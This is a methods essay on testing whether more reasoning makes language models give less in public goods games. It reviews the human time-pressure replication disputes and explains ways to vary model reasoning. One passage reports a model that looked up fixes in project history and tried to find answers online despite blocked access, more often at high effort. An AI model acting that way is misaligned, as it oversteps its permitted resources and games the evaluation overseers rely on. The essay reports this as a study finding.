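But the amount of reasoning a model writes down is only a partial measure of how much it deliberates. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and it may compare the payoffs internally. A long chain of thought may also repeat a conclusion the model would have reached without it.

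There is also no evidence that a model's short answer is an "intuition" in the human sense. The social heuristics hypothesis is about habits that people form because cooperation has benefited them. A language model hasn't spent years dealing with neighbours and colleagues who return favours. Its immediate generosity could come from human writing about sharing or, as Li and Shirado suggest, from its training. GPT-4o nearly always contributed when it answered at once, even though the hypothesis predicts the strongest effect in newcomers to public goods games and models have probably been trained on a great deal of writing about these games.

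Bear and Rand's agents also use deliberation specifically to find out whether they will meet their partner again. A prompt usually gives a model this information, or leaves it uncertain however long the model reasons. Their agents deliberate when they expect to gain more from it than they lose, while in a same-model comparison the experimenter decides how much the model reasons. The prediction about payoffs does not depend on any of these parallels. If a model gives less after reasoning because it concludes that giving is unprofitable, the same reasoning should not reduce its contributions when each token it gives returns more than it costs.

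## Attempts to replicate the human effect and the disputes over them

Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, ran five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, and none confirmed that time pressure makes people more generous. They argued that Rand, Greene and Nowak had found the effect in 2012 only because they left out the people who missed the 10-second deadline, about half of those under time pressure.

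The alternative is an intention-to-treat estimate, which keeps every participant in the assigned condition, whether or not they complied. Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, gives this estimate for the two original time-limit studies combined. People under time pressure gave 6.0 percentage points more of their endowment, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 10.9. Excluding participants who didn't comply had made the effect look larger, but a smaller effect remained when everyone was included.

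### Experience, wording and tighter deadlines

Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, compared time pressure with delay eight times, using the same four-player game and workers from Mechanical Turk. In their first experiment, some participants played with people and others with computers that contributed at random. If quick generosity is a habit learned from dealing with people, time pressure should raise giving only when the partners are human. Time pressure had no significant effect on giving with either human or computer partners.

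In the next three experiments, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester removed the differences between their procedure and the original one. For instance, their first experiment had included a worked example of the payoffs, which might have made everyone deliberate, so they went back to the 2012 instructions. They still found no effect. Rand's group had argued that experience with such games weakens the effect, so a final experiment tested only people who said they had never played one. They gave 19.4 cents out of 40 under time pressure and 21.7 cents with a delay. But only 74 people remained in the analysis, so the result is still compatible with time pressure increasing giving by nearly 5 cents.

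Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester describe the combined effect of all eight comparisons as slightly negative. Averaging their published means, with more weight on the more precise comparisons, instead gives a slightly positive effect of about 1 cent out of a 40-cent endowment (95% interval −1.3 to 3.2 cents). Both results are compatible with no effect, but the second is also compatible with a positive effect of about 8% of the endowment.

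Many participants did not understand the payoffs. If all four players put in 10 of their 40 cents, each ends up with 50: the 30 they kept and 20 from the pot. Only 10% of participants in the first experiment gave the correct answer. Another 33% said 20 cents, which leaves out the money each player kept. People who can't work out the payoffs are unlikely to discover by deliberating that giving is unprofitable. However, the results were similar among the 43% who gave one of these two answers.

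The wording of the game may also matter. Cone and Rand found that time pressure significantly increased giving when the instructions described a competition (p = 0.014) but not in the standard version (p = 0.375), and the effect differed significantly between the two versions (p = 0.018). Their analysis kept all 751 participants, including those who missed the time limits. The pattern held when they added 899 people from an earlier study.

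Their explanation, that the competitive wording made a familiar game feel new, is compatible with the social heuristics hypothesis. But Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester found no such effect among newcomers, for whom the standard game should also have been new. People who had to choose quickly gave more in the competitive version than in the standard one, whereas people merely following the tone of the instructions would have given less.

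Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, questioned whether the earlier deadlines had forced anyone to act on intuition. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which players could give any part of their money and the partner received double the amount given. They put the instructions and the decision on one screen so that players had no time to think before the clock started. One group had 10 seconds to read and choose, while the other had to take at least 30.

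People in the 10-second group gave about 11 percentage points less, and the difference was about 14 points among newcomers. Capraro and Cococcioni conclude that people's very first impulse is selfish and that applying cooperative habits takes a little thought, because people must recognise that the new situation resembles a familiar one.

A problem with this result is that the survey ejected anyone who failed a comprehension question, and people who had rushed through the instructions failed more often. That left 355 people under pressure and 482 with a delay. Capraro and Cococcioni calculate that the missing 127 would have had to give at least 60% of their money to make the difference non-significant, which they think unlikely because average giving was well below 50%. But people who misunderstand such a game may be more generous, as they were in Rand and Kraft-Todd's standard version of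 the game. The missing people might therefore have given more than average, though probably not enough to reverse the result.

Their second experiment tired participants with a demanding task instead of rushing them. This did not significantly change giving overall (p = 0.44 among 1,157 people), although giving fell among newcomers.

### Twenty-one laboratories

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) ran the largest test, reported in *Registered Replication Report*. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries repeated the 2012 laboratory study with 3,596 participants, most of them students. The laboratories committed to their methods in advance, and Rand advised on the protocol and supplied the original materials. Each student received $4 or a local equivalent and played once, under the original time limits.

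When Bouwmeester and colleagues included every participant in the analysis, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, with a 95% interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Results in individual laboratories ranged from −9.4 to 7.9 points, about as much variation as chance would produce. The original laboratory estimate was 8.6 points, but its interval, from −1.84 to 19.00, also included zero.

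Excluding everyone who missed the time limits changed the result. Students under time pressure now gave 10.37 points more than those told to wait, not far from the 15.31 points in the original study. But only 34.1% of the students under pressure had answered in time, while 92.5% of the delay group had waited as told, so the exclusions removed about two-thirds of the first group and very few of the second.

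The effect did not appear under either of the conditions that the social heuristics hypothesis attaches to it. The difference was −2.19 points after excluding people who had played such games before, and time pressure did not have a more positive effect on students who trusted other people more.

### How dropping slow people can create an effect

Exclusions alone can produce such a result. Suppose each condition has 30 quick deciders who give 70% of their money and 60 slow deciders who give 55%, regardless of the time limit. Under time pressure, only the quick deciders meet the deadline, while in the delay condition everyone waits.

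| | Time pressure | Delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift, everyone kept | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| People left after exclusions | 30 quick | 30 quick, 60 slow | |
| Average gift after exclusions | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The 10-point difference comes entirely from comparing quick deciders with a mixture of quick and slow ones. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but the exclusions made them differ.

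At one Danish laboratory in the replication project, excluding people who broke the time limits changed the difference in giving between the time-pressure and delay groups from −7.5 points to +13.3. The 107 students under pressure gave 53.5% on average, compared with 61.0% in the delay group. The 42 who answered in time gave 73.3%, so the other 65 gave only about 41%.

These figures can't show whether the quick students gave more because of the deadline or because they were generous people who decide quickly. Bouwmeester and colleagues consider the second explanation more straightforward, because the deadline made no difference to the groups as a whole.

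### Rand's reply

Rand points out that the project reproduced the published result when it used the published method. He accepts that this method doesn't establish the cause, but argues that the intention-to-treat estimate is also misleading. If only a third of people under time pressure decided quickly, including the other two-thirds in the average dilutes any effect on those who did. He divides the top of the confidence interval, 1.86 points, by the 34.1% compliance rate and concludes that the true effect could be as large as 5.45 points.

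This calculation ignores the 7.5% of the delay group who answered early. Allowing for them raises the limit to about 7 points. Dilution could therefore have hidden a modest effect of time pressure, but it can't explain how a true effect of 10 points would produce an overall difference of zero.

For that to be true, the deadline must have made the people who missed it less generous, by about 6 points on average. Rand suggests that the project's countdown, which the original study had not used, could have caused this. Participants who saw it reach zero could still choose, so they may have answered at random, started to deliberate in surprise, or become annoyed with the experimenter. Rand had proposed the countdown himself, and he acknowledges that he thought of these objections only after seeing the results. The data can't show whether he is right, because for many participants the software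 recorded only when they submitted their final choice, not whether they had changed it after time ran out.

He also offers two analyses against the claim that exclusions created the effect. In the first, he adjusted for the traits that the laboratories had measured, such as trust and experience. If the people who complied were more generous because of those traits, the adjustment should have shrunk the difference, but the difference rose slightly, to 11.8 points. The adjustment can't rule out unmeasured traits, which could include being a fast decider.

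The second analysis compares laboratories. If excluding people who missed the deadline reveals a real effect that they had diluted, the effect should grow most in the laboratories where it was already larger among all participants. Rand found a weak correlation of this kind (r = 0.36, p = 0.057). When he deliberately excluded people according to how much they gave, the correlation was strongly negative. This is some evidence that meeting the deadline isn't just a stand-in for being generous, but it comes from 21 laboratories and an analysis that Rand designed after seeing the results.

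### A deadline that people met

Isler and colleagues avoided the dispute by getting most people to comply with the time limits. Their 935 British participants practised with the on-screen slider before the game and were told that they would earn nothing from the task if they broke the time limit. As a result, 90.0% of those under time pressure and 92.7% of those with a delay complied, so excluding the rest made little difference to the results.

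Among the 314 people who read instructions close to the original ones, those under pressure gave 7.4 percentage points more. This difference is significant on the rank-based test the researchers used (p = 0.025), although the ordinary confidence interval, −0.2 to 15.1, just includes zero. Excluding the few people who broke the limits reduces the difference to 7.1 points.

Two other groups received longer explanations. In the group that read the formulas and numerical examples economists usually provide, the difference disappeared (−0.5 points). The group that tried out contributions on an on-screen calculator gave 4.8 points more under time pressure, but this was not significant. Isler and colleagues had expected the formulas to make everyone deliberate and so weaken the effect of a deadline. Their results fit that expectation, but with about 300 people in each group, the gap between 7.4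 and −0.5 points could also be chance.

The formulas didn't help people understand the game, either. Only 31.8% of those who read them could say which contribution was best for themselves and which was best for the group, compared with 43.3% after the short instructions and 51.4% with the calculator. With the short instructions, time pressure had a significant effect among people who answered both questions correctly but not among the rest. We would expect this if deliberation works by revealing the payoffs, but the effects in the two groups do not differ significantly.

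The experiment shows that time pressure can raise giving even when no participants are excluded from the analysis. But it is one moderately sized study, and its lower estimates overlap with the range of effects consistent with the 21 laboratories' results. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) again found no effect of time pressure (p = 0.65), even after excluding participants who had misunderstood the game.

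### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), pooled experiments that had encouraged intuition or deliberation in various ways. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 17.3% in games where keeping one's money always pays best. It made no significant difference in games where cooperating can pay, for instance because a partner may respond later. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern.

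Time pressure contributed little to that result. Rand reports that methods with better compliance still showed a strong effect when he included every participant, while time pressure showed one only when he excluded some. The table gives the effect of time pressure with and without these exclusions, in percentage points of the endowment.

| Data | Everyone kept | Only people who met the time limits |
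|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory study, 2012 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Time-pressure studies in Rand's meta-analysis | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Bouwmeester and colleagues | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Isler and colleagues, short instructions | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The results also differed by research group. Isler and colleagues count 27 studies of time limits in Rand's meta-analysis, 12 of them by groups unconnected with his, and none of those 12 found a positive effect. Rand reports that his own laboratory's 15 studies, with 5,831 participants, show a positive effect when combined, even with no participants excluded. He included all of his laboratory's studies, published or not, so selective publication can't explain the difference. His participants or procedures may have been more likely to produce the effect, but nobody has identified the feature responsible.

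Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, pooled 82 experiments that put people under time pressure, gave them something to remember while they chose, tired them beforehand, or told them what kind of thinking to rely on. Overall, intuition raised cooperation, though by much less than in earlier meta-analyses. That increase depended entirely on six experiments that told participants to let emotion rather than reason guide them. Without those six, there was no detectable effect.

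The disagreement is largely about whether telling people to follow their emotions reduces deliberation. It may well do so, but it also tells them which considerations should count. People given this instruction may think just as long but pay more attention to how others will feel. They may also guess that the researcher hopes for a warm-hearted answer. Deadlines and memory tasks don't suggest how people should answer, and the pooled results from those methods are close to zero.

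Both teams also had a stake in the outcome. Rand was testing his own hypothesis, and several of Kvarven's co-authors, including Tinghög, had published failed replications or critiques of it. Their disagreement is still unusually easy to examine because it depends on a few experiments.

In *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020), Anna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens pooled 22 studies of altruistic giving, as in the dictator game, with more than 12,000 participants. On average, promoting intuition had an effect very close to zero. Because this average could hide opposite effects in different people, they ran a new experiment to detect such effects and found little sign of them. But the dictator game requires almost no calculation, so if deliberation lowers giving by revealing that it is unprofitable, the effect could be absent there and still exist in public goods games.

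A later experiment by Isler, Simon Gächter and colleagues suggests that averaging over different games may help hide the effects of deliberation. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation* (2021) compared a game in which people put money into a common pot with one in which they decide whether to leave money in a pot that is already full. Deliberation tended to increase free-riding in the first game but increased cooperation in the second, so the two effects could cancel out in a meta-analysis that combined the games.

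### What a fast decision shows

Even a reliable link between speed and giving would not prove that generosity is intuitive, because choices also take longer when they are hard.

In 2015, Ian Krajbich and colleagues showed that changing a game's payoffs can reverse the link between speed and generosity. If a public goods game returns 0.95 tokens to the contributor for each token contributed, contributors lose almost nothing, so most people find it easy to give, and the few who keep their money tend to hesitate. If the return falls to 0.3, keeping becomes the easy choice and givers hesitate. An experimenter who looked only at response times would conclude that people are intuitively generous in the first game and intuitively selfish in the second, although the participants and their way of thinking are the same.

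Anthony Evans, Kyle Dillon and Rand himself reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They found that people who gave an intermediate amount took longer to decide than those who gave everything or nothing, and they attributed the delay to inner conflict rather than reflection.

Randomly assigning people to a deadline avoids this problem, but excluding those who miss the deadline brings it back. This leaves those who found the choice easy, and in a game where giving appeals to most people, they will tend to give.

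Myrseth and Wollbrant examined the data behind two of the papers by Rand and his colleagues and found that the vast majority of decisions took more than four seconds, even under time pressure. Even relatively fast decisions could therefore have left time for thought. In six of Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's eight comparisons, people under time pressure took less than four seconds on average and were no more generous, though they too had already read the instructions.

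Fast generosity may also be a mistake. In the standard game, the most profitable contribution is zero, so any error makes a player look generous. María Recalde, Arno Riedl and Lise Vesterlund, in *Error-prone inference from response time* (2018), changed the payoffs so that the most profitable contribution lay partway up the scale. Fast deciders gave more than slow ones when that contribution was below the midpoint, and less when it was above. They barely responded to the payoffs, so whether they appeared generous or selfish depended on where the experimenters had put the most profitable contribution.

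Cone and Rand had anticipated a version of this objection. If hurried people chose at random, their average contribution would move towards 50% of the endowment, but in Cone and Rand's competitive game contributions moved away from 50% and towards 100%. This rules out purely random choice as the explanation in that game, but not a mistake that consistently raises contributions. For example, a hurried reader who notices that the experimenter doubles all contributions, but misses that four people share the result, would wrongly think that giving is profitable.

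### Faults to avoid in a test on models

Language models, like people, can fail to follow instructions about how long to think. A model may write out the payoffs first when told to answer at once, or stop after two sentences when told to think at length. The 2017 project suggests that asking is not enough, so an experimenter should use a setting that the model can't ignore, where one exists, and record how much the model wrote in every trial.

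Token limits can cause the same problem as missed deadlines. Suppose a model has a short limit and runs out of space in 30 of 100 trials before it names a choice. If those are the trials in which it had begun to compare the payoffs, discarding them leaves too many immediate decisions to give among the other 70, and the model looks more generous at low effort than it is. Discarding refusals or answers in the wrong format can also bias the comparison if they are more common at one level of effort than at another. It is safer to analyse every trial in its assigned condition, report the missing choices separately, and check how far the result depends on what they might have been, as Capraro and Cococcioni did for their missing participants.

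Filtering for comprehension carries a similar risk. A model that reasons more will probably answer more questions about the rules correctly, so keeping only the trials with correct answers would remove more trials from the low-effort condition. Experimenters still need to test whether the model understands the game, but they can do so without excluding the trials with wrong answers.

A test should control the wording of its instructions as carefully as the amount of reasoning. Human results changed when the game was described as competitive, and also when the common pot started full instead of empty. A model that gives less when it reasons more under one description may not do so under another, so a test should include several descriptions. Instructions to reason more or less should also not change the model's goal. "Trust your feelings" and "work out your best payoff" resemble the emotion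 instructions that Kvarven and colleagues singled out, since each specifies what to care about as well as how much to think.

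## Choosing how to vary reasoning while the weights stay fixed

With the weights fixed, an experimenter can vary how much a model reasons by changing the prompt, turning a thinking mode on or off, choosing an effort level, limiting the number of tokens, or interrupting the reasoning as the model writes it. Each method changes something besides the amount of reasoning, and that other change could also affect how much the model gives.

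### Checking that two modes share weights

Checking that the weights stay fixed is easy for an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights. The experimenter only has to confirm that every condition runs from the same downloaded files. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 fail this check because DeepSeek publishes them as separate sets of weights. According to R1's model card, DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model. The two have the same size and architecture, so a list of specifications wouldn't reveal the difference.

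When a company keeps its weights private, experimenters have to rely on its word that two reasoning settings use the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet qualifies because Anthropic describes it as the same model with extended thinking on or off. For newer models, Anthropic's *Effort* presents effort levels as a way to trade thoroughness against token use "with a single model". A shared family name is weaker evidence that the weights are the same. OpenAI says the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 can reuse one another's stored reasoning, but it lists them as separate models, so an experiment comparing Sol with Luna would be comparing different models.

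The experimenter should request the exact same model name in every condition and record the name returned with each reply. Alternating between conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the next, also helps. If the company updates the model partway through, the update then affects all conditions about equally.

Even with the weights and prompt fixed, something other than reasoning can change how much a model gives. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered how much one Llama model gave by editing its internal activity, without varying how much it reasoned. Nobody outside a company can fully check what else one of its settings changes.

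### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model to reply with only the letter of the option it chooses in one condition, and to think step by step before answering in the other. This works on any capable model, including older ones with no thinking mode. Li and Shirado used it to vary GPT-4o's reasoning.

Prompting is a less reliable way to control reasoning in models that decide for themselves whether to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage thinking or "Please think hard before responding" to encourage it. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording, and advises users to compare how often the model thinks with and without the phrase. Telling the model to reply with one letter is even less reliable because this restricts only the visible reply, and a reasoning model can still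 write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning first.

The method's main drawback is that the model reads different words in the two conditions. Another phrase Anthropic suggests is that the task "involves multistep reasoning". In a public goods game, this could lead the model to treat a choice about sharing as an exercise with a correct answer. It is safer to ask for about 150 words of reasoning without giving a purpose or hinting that the task is hard. The experimenter should also try several wordings, since an effect that appears with only one of them probably comes from the wording.

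Prompts are the best choice for models that offer no other control over reasoning, and for repeating older experiments. On newer models, they are more useful for checking a result obtained with a reasoning setting.

### Turning thinking on and off

Some models have a switch that stops them from writing a separate thinking passage before the reply. Unlike prompting, this lets the experimenter keep the same wording in both conditions. However, developers may train the two modes differently in models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3.

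By late 2026, several leading models no longer had such a switch. The table combines documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud (*Thinking*) with the settings used in the experiments in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Can users turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes, before the reply, at low to high effort |
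| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at low to high effort |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not with certainty; the lowest level is "minimal" |
| Kimi K3 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2, Inkling | Yes |

According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the "minimal" setting is equivalent to no thinking for most queries but does not guarantee it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that stops the model from thinking before it replies but still lets it think between uses of external tools, such as web searches. With this setting, the model should not think in a game without tools.

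Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning, because it can write out its working in the visible reply. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still produce "reasoning-style text" when its thinking budget is zero. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest the problem can be large. They gave eight models 30 problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for secondary school students. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 79.7% correctly, close to its 72.3% at low effort. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 7.3% correctly with reasoning off, compared with 89.7% at low effort.

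Claude Sonnet 5 is unlikely to have solved that many competition problems by answering immediately. It probably worked them out in its visible replies, which the test allowed, while Terra did much less of this. If so, comparing "off" with "low" on Claude Sonnet 5 would mostly compare reasoning in different parts of the response, and we would learn little about the effect of reasoning from finding no difference in giving.

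To prevent this, the experimenter can give the model the same instruction in every condition, to reply with only its choice, and then count the tokens in the visible reply. On Claude models, the effort level should also stay the same when thinking is turned on or off, because it is a separate setting with its own effects. For example, an experimenter could run Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort in both conditions and change only whether thinking is on.

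An on/off switch for reasoning is the best option when a test needs a condition with no reasoning. On Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, however, the experimenter can only compare less reasoning with more.

### Choosing an effort level

Effort levels are now the most common control, and they usually run from "low" to "high" or "max". OpenAI describes its setting as guiding how much the model thinks, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* calls the levels "relative allowances" for thinking. Anthropic's setting is broader because it affects every token in the response, including visible text and tool use.

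The size of these effects varies between models. Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten those of Claude Opus 5. Peter Mühlbacher, writing for FutureSearch, reports that effort on Claude 4.6 also affected how thoroughly the model cross-checked its results and whether it followed instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets general rules before a conversation. A model that skips an instruction at low effort may misunderstand the game, so how much it gives could change for reasons other than how far it has worked out the payoffs.

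The prompt may also differ between effort levels, even if the experimenter doesn't change it. Anthropic's software writes the effort value into the prompt. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to follow effort keywords in the system prompt. Other developers use different methods. DeepSeek trained specialist models under different length penalties, then trained V4 to imitate them. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token.

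Two models set to "high" may reason by very different amounts. The amount can also change between versions of one model line. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. An experimenter can compare levels within a model, but shouldn't treat "high" as the same amount of reasoning on two models.

More effort can also change what a model does with its reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol programming tasks in which the correct fix was sometimes available in the project's history. The model read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and blocked most internet access, it still tried to find answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high. A model with web access might similarly look up how people play a public goods game and base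 its choice on what it read. Experiments on giving should not offer the model tools unless they are studying tool use.

### How much reasoning a level produces

The name of a reasoning level is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every level, so a higher cost did not mean more tasks solved. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The effect of changing the level can also depend on the task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, going from low to extra-high multiplied the cost by 2.5 on a set of tasks in a computer terminal and by about 4.5 on a set of programming tasks.

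These figures are costs, which include more than reasoning. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 14.7 calls to the model at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high, and each call added another charge for reading the earlier steps. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, because it took many more steps. This is less of a problem in a one-shot game, which normally needs only one call, but it is a good reason to count reasoning tokens instead of money.

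Another problem is that raising effort may add little reasoning when the game is easy. OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level of effort. Sun and colleagues found that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that adjusts to difficulty. These descriptions are compatible, because a multiple of a small number can still be small. If a model writes 60 tokens of reasoning about a dictator game at low effort, and high effort triples this, it writes 180 tokens, perhaps a short paragraph more. If giving doesn't change, the experiment has shown only that 120 more tokens of reasoning made no difference.

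A low-effort condition may also mix trials with and without reasoning. According to Anthropic's July 2026 guidance, Claude almost always thinks at high effort, may skip thinking on simple queries at medium effort, and skips it on simple tasks at low effort.

Simple problems can also lead to long reasoning. In one of Google Cloud's code samples, a Gemini model uses 886 thinking tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, which many people could do in their heads. A short trial run of the actual game, with perhaps 20 decisions at each reasoning level, will show which levels differ enough to be worth comparing.

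When experimenters reach a model through another company's service, the service may convert their reasoning setting to a different one. Vercel's gateway converts every effort level except "low" to "high" on Gemini 3 models unless the user sends Google's own setting. Someone who used it to compare "medium" with "high" would run the same condition twice and might conclude that reasoning has no effect. T-Systems' *Reasoning* lists "none" as an accepted value for Claude Opus 5.5, although Anthropic says users can't turn off that model's thinking. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* warns that older OpenAI reasoning models produce hidden reasoning even when a user of Docker's software sets the budget to "none".

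Documentation can also be inconsistent. Docker says that only GPT-5.6 and later models accept "none", but Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists that value as the default for GPT-5.1. It's best to use the developer's own interface where possible and to check the token counts to confirm that the setting worked.

### Setting a token limit

Companies use two kinds of token limit, but only a thinking budget, which applies to the reasoning alone, is suitable for varying reasoning. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, users can set this budget anywhere up to 24,576 tokens, though Google describes it as guidance that the model may overshoot or undershoot. For Claude 4 models, AWS's *Extended thinking* describes the budget as the most tokens the model may use for internal reasoning.

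A budget sets an upper limit on reasoning, so raising it has no effect if the model would have stopped sooner. If a model uses 400 tokens to reason about a game, budgets of 2,000 and 20,000 will probably produce the same behaviour. Budgets are most useful for restricting a model that reasons at length by default, and the experimenter can find suitable values by first measuring how many tokens the model uses without a limit.

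The other kind is a hard cap on the whole output, including both reasoning and answer. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the cap before any visible text appears. To avoid losing the trials with the most reasoning, the cap should be the same in every condition and high enough that models almost never reach it. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens to start with, and Sun and colleagues allowed 128,000 for each mathematics problem at every effort level.

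### Cutting off or extending the reasoning

Open-weight models allow more exact control, because the experimenter can edit the text while the model is writing it. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, which can shorten or lengthen the reasoning. To shorten it, the software stops the reasoning after a chosen number of tokens and inserts the marker that normally ends it, so the model moves on to its answer. To lengthen it, the software replaces that marker with "Wait" when the model writes the marker, and the model usually continues reasoning.

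In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason for a length stated in the prompt. The training changes the weights, but an experimenter can then vary the length without changing them again. Inkling's numerical effort value is a later version of a similar idea. Alibaba instead built a thinking budget into Qwen3, as Sun and colleagues describe, and enforces it by stopping the reasoning while the model is running.

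Cutting off the reasoning allows an experiment that changing effort levels does not. The experimenter lets the model write one complete chain of thought about the game, then makes copies that stop after 0, 50, 100 and 200 tokens, and forces an answer from each. If the model contributes when the chain stops at 50 tokens but keeps its points when it stops at 100, the experimenter can search the text in between for what changed the choice, such as a payoff comparison or a sentence about maximising its own earnings. The copies all come from the same chain, so the difference can't be due to chains starting out differently.

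Cutting off a model's reasoning may force it to answer in a situation its training did not prepare it for. A model that has always finished reasoning before answering may continue reasoning in the answer, or pick the first option it can name. The experimenter can test for this by cutting off the reasoning at the same points and asking a question that needs no calculation, such as which option comes second in the list. If the model gets this wrong, its forced choices in the game are poor evidence of its willingness to cooperate.

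With open weights, the experimenter can also read the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If the letters for "contribute" and "keep" together receive only 30%, the model was probably about to write something else. For a model such as Qwen3, the developer's own way of stopping the reasoning is safer than an improvised one.

Extending the reasoning with "Wait" has a different side effect. The word suggests that the reasoning so far may be wrong, so the model may switch its choice for that reason alone, as GPT-4o may have done when Li and Shirado asked it to reconsider. Cutting reasoning short therefore usually gives better evidence than extending it. These techniques suit experiments that need precise amounts of reasoning, provided the research question can be studied with an open-weight model.

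### Recording the reasoning and choosing the levels

Whichever method the experimenter uses, the record for each decision should include the setting, the number of reasoning and visible tokens, whether the response finished, and the choice. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response but hides the reasoning. Google also reports a count of thinking tokens, but its models return only a summary of their thinking, and the summary's length is not a substitute for the count. For Claude, the experimenter can record whether a thinking passage appears and the total number of output tokens. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can count the tokens directly.

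This invented log shows seven decisions in a public goods game with a hard cap of 4,096 output tokens.

| Decision | Setting | Reasoning tokens | Visible tokens | Finished? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 0 | 3 | Yes | Contribute |
| 2 | Off | 0 | 214 | Yes | Keep |
| 3 | Low | 0 | 3 | Yes | Contribute |
| 4 | Low | 96 | 3 | Yes | Contribute |
| 5 | High | 118 | 3 | Yes | Keep |
| 6 | High | 2,940 | 3 | Yes | Keep |
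| 7 | High | 4,096 | 0 | No | None |

Summarizing the choices by setting would hide several problems. In decision 2, the model almost certainly reasoned in its visible reply, although thinking was off. In decision 3, it skipped thinking, so that trial was no different from one with thinking off. In decision 5, it used only 22 more reasoning tokens than in decision 4, despite the higher setting. In decision 7, it ran out of space before it chose.

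If such cases are common, the experimenter should rerun the whole test with a stricter answer format or a higher cap. Deleting those trials would bring back the bias that affected the human studies. Sorting trials by how much the model reasoned, instead of by their assigned setting, causes a similar problem, because a model may write more when a choice is difficult.

A test should use at least three levels of reasoning, such as off, low and high. With only off and high, a fall in giving could come from the extra reasoning or from switching to a mode that the developer trained differently. The low level helps separate these explanations. If giving falls between off and low but not between low and high, either could be responsible, because a few steps of reasoning may be enough to compare the payoffs. If giving falls again between low and high, the switch can't explain the second fall, because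 thinking was on at both levels.

The settings must also produce different amounts of reasoning in practice. An experimenter might choose three settings whose median reasoning in the trial run was 0, 150 and 1,500 tokens, and report those figures alongside the names of the settings. For a model whose reasoning can't be turned off, low, medium and max may work if their token counts are far enough apart. Such a test can't show what the model would do without reasoning, and it will miss any effect that is already complete at the lowest setting.

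## Choosing games in which calculation and disposition predict different results

In the standard public goods game, where a player gets back 0.5 points for each point contributed, a model might contribute less at high reasoning effort than at low effort. Better strategic calculation or a weaker cooperative disposition would each produce this result. So would habitual defection, meaning keeping one's points in anything that looks like a textbook game, whatever the payoffs. A model that writes more has more opportunity to recognise the game and recall that the textbook answer is to defect.

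Some models seem to defect without regard to the payoffs. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to be either cooperative or selfish and had them play four games. In one, the Harmony game, players earn 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the partner does. Yet pairs of "selfish" Mistral Large agents defected almost every time in one-shot play, just as they did in the prisoner's dilemma, and earned 1 each when they could have earned 5. They may have read "selfish" as an instruction to defect, or they may have been trying to earn more than their partner.

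A habit like this may not need any reasoning at the moment of choice. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected with reasoning on or off. They speculate that developers train all modern models on reasoning written by other models. A model trained this way could learn to repeat the conclusion without working through the steps.

### Making contributions profitable

The simplest way to separate calculation from habit is to change the multiplier in the prompt. With four players and a multiplier of 6, each point contributed returns 1.5 points to the contributor. If nobody else contributes, a player with 100 points ends with 150 by contributing them and 100 by keeping them. Each other player who contributes 100 points adds 150 to either total, so contributing always earns 50 points more. With a multiplier of 2, keeping always earns 50 points more.

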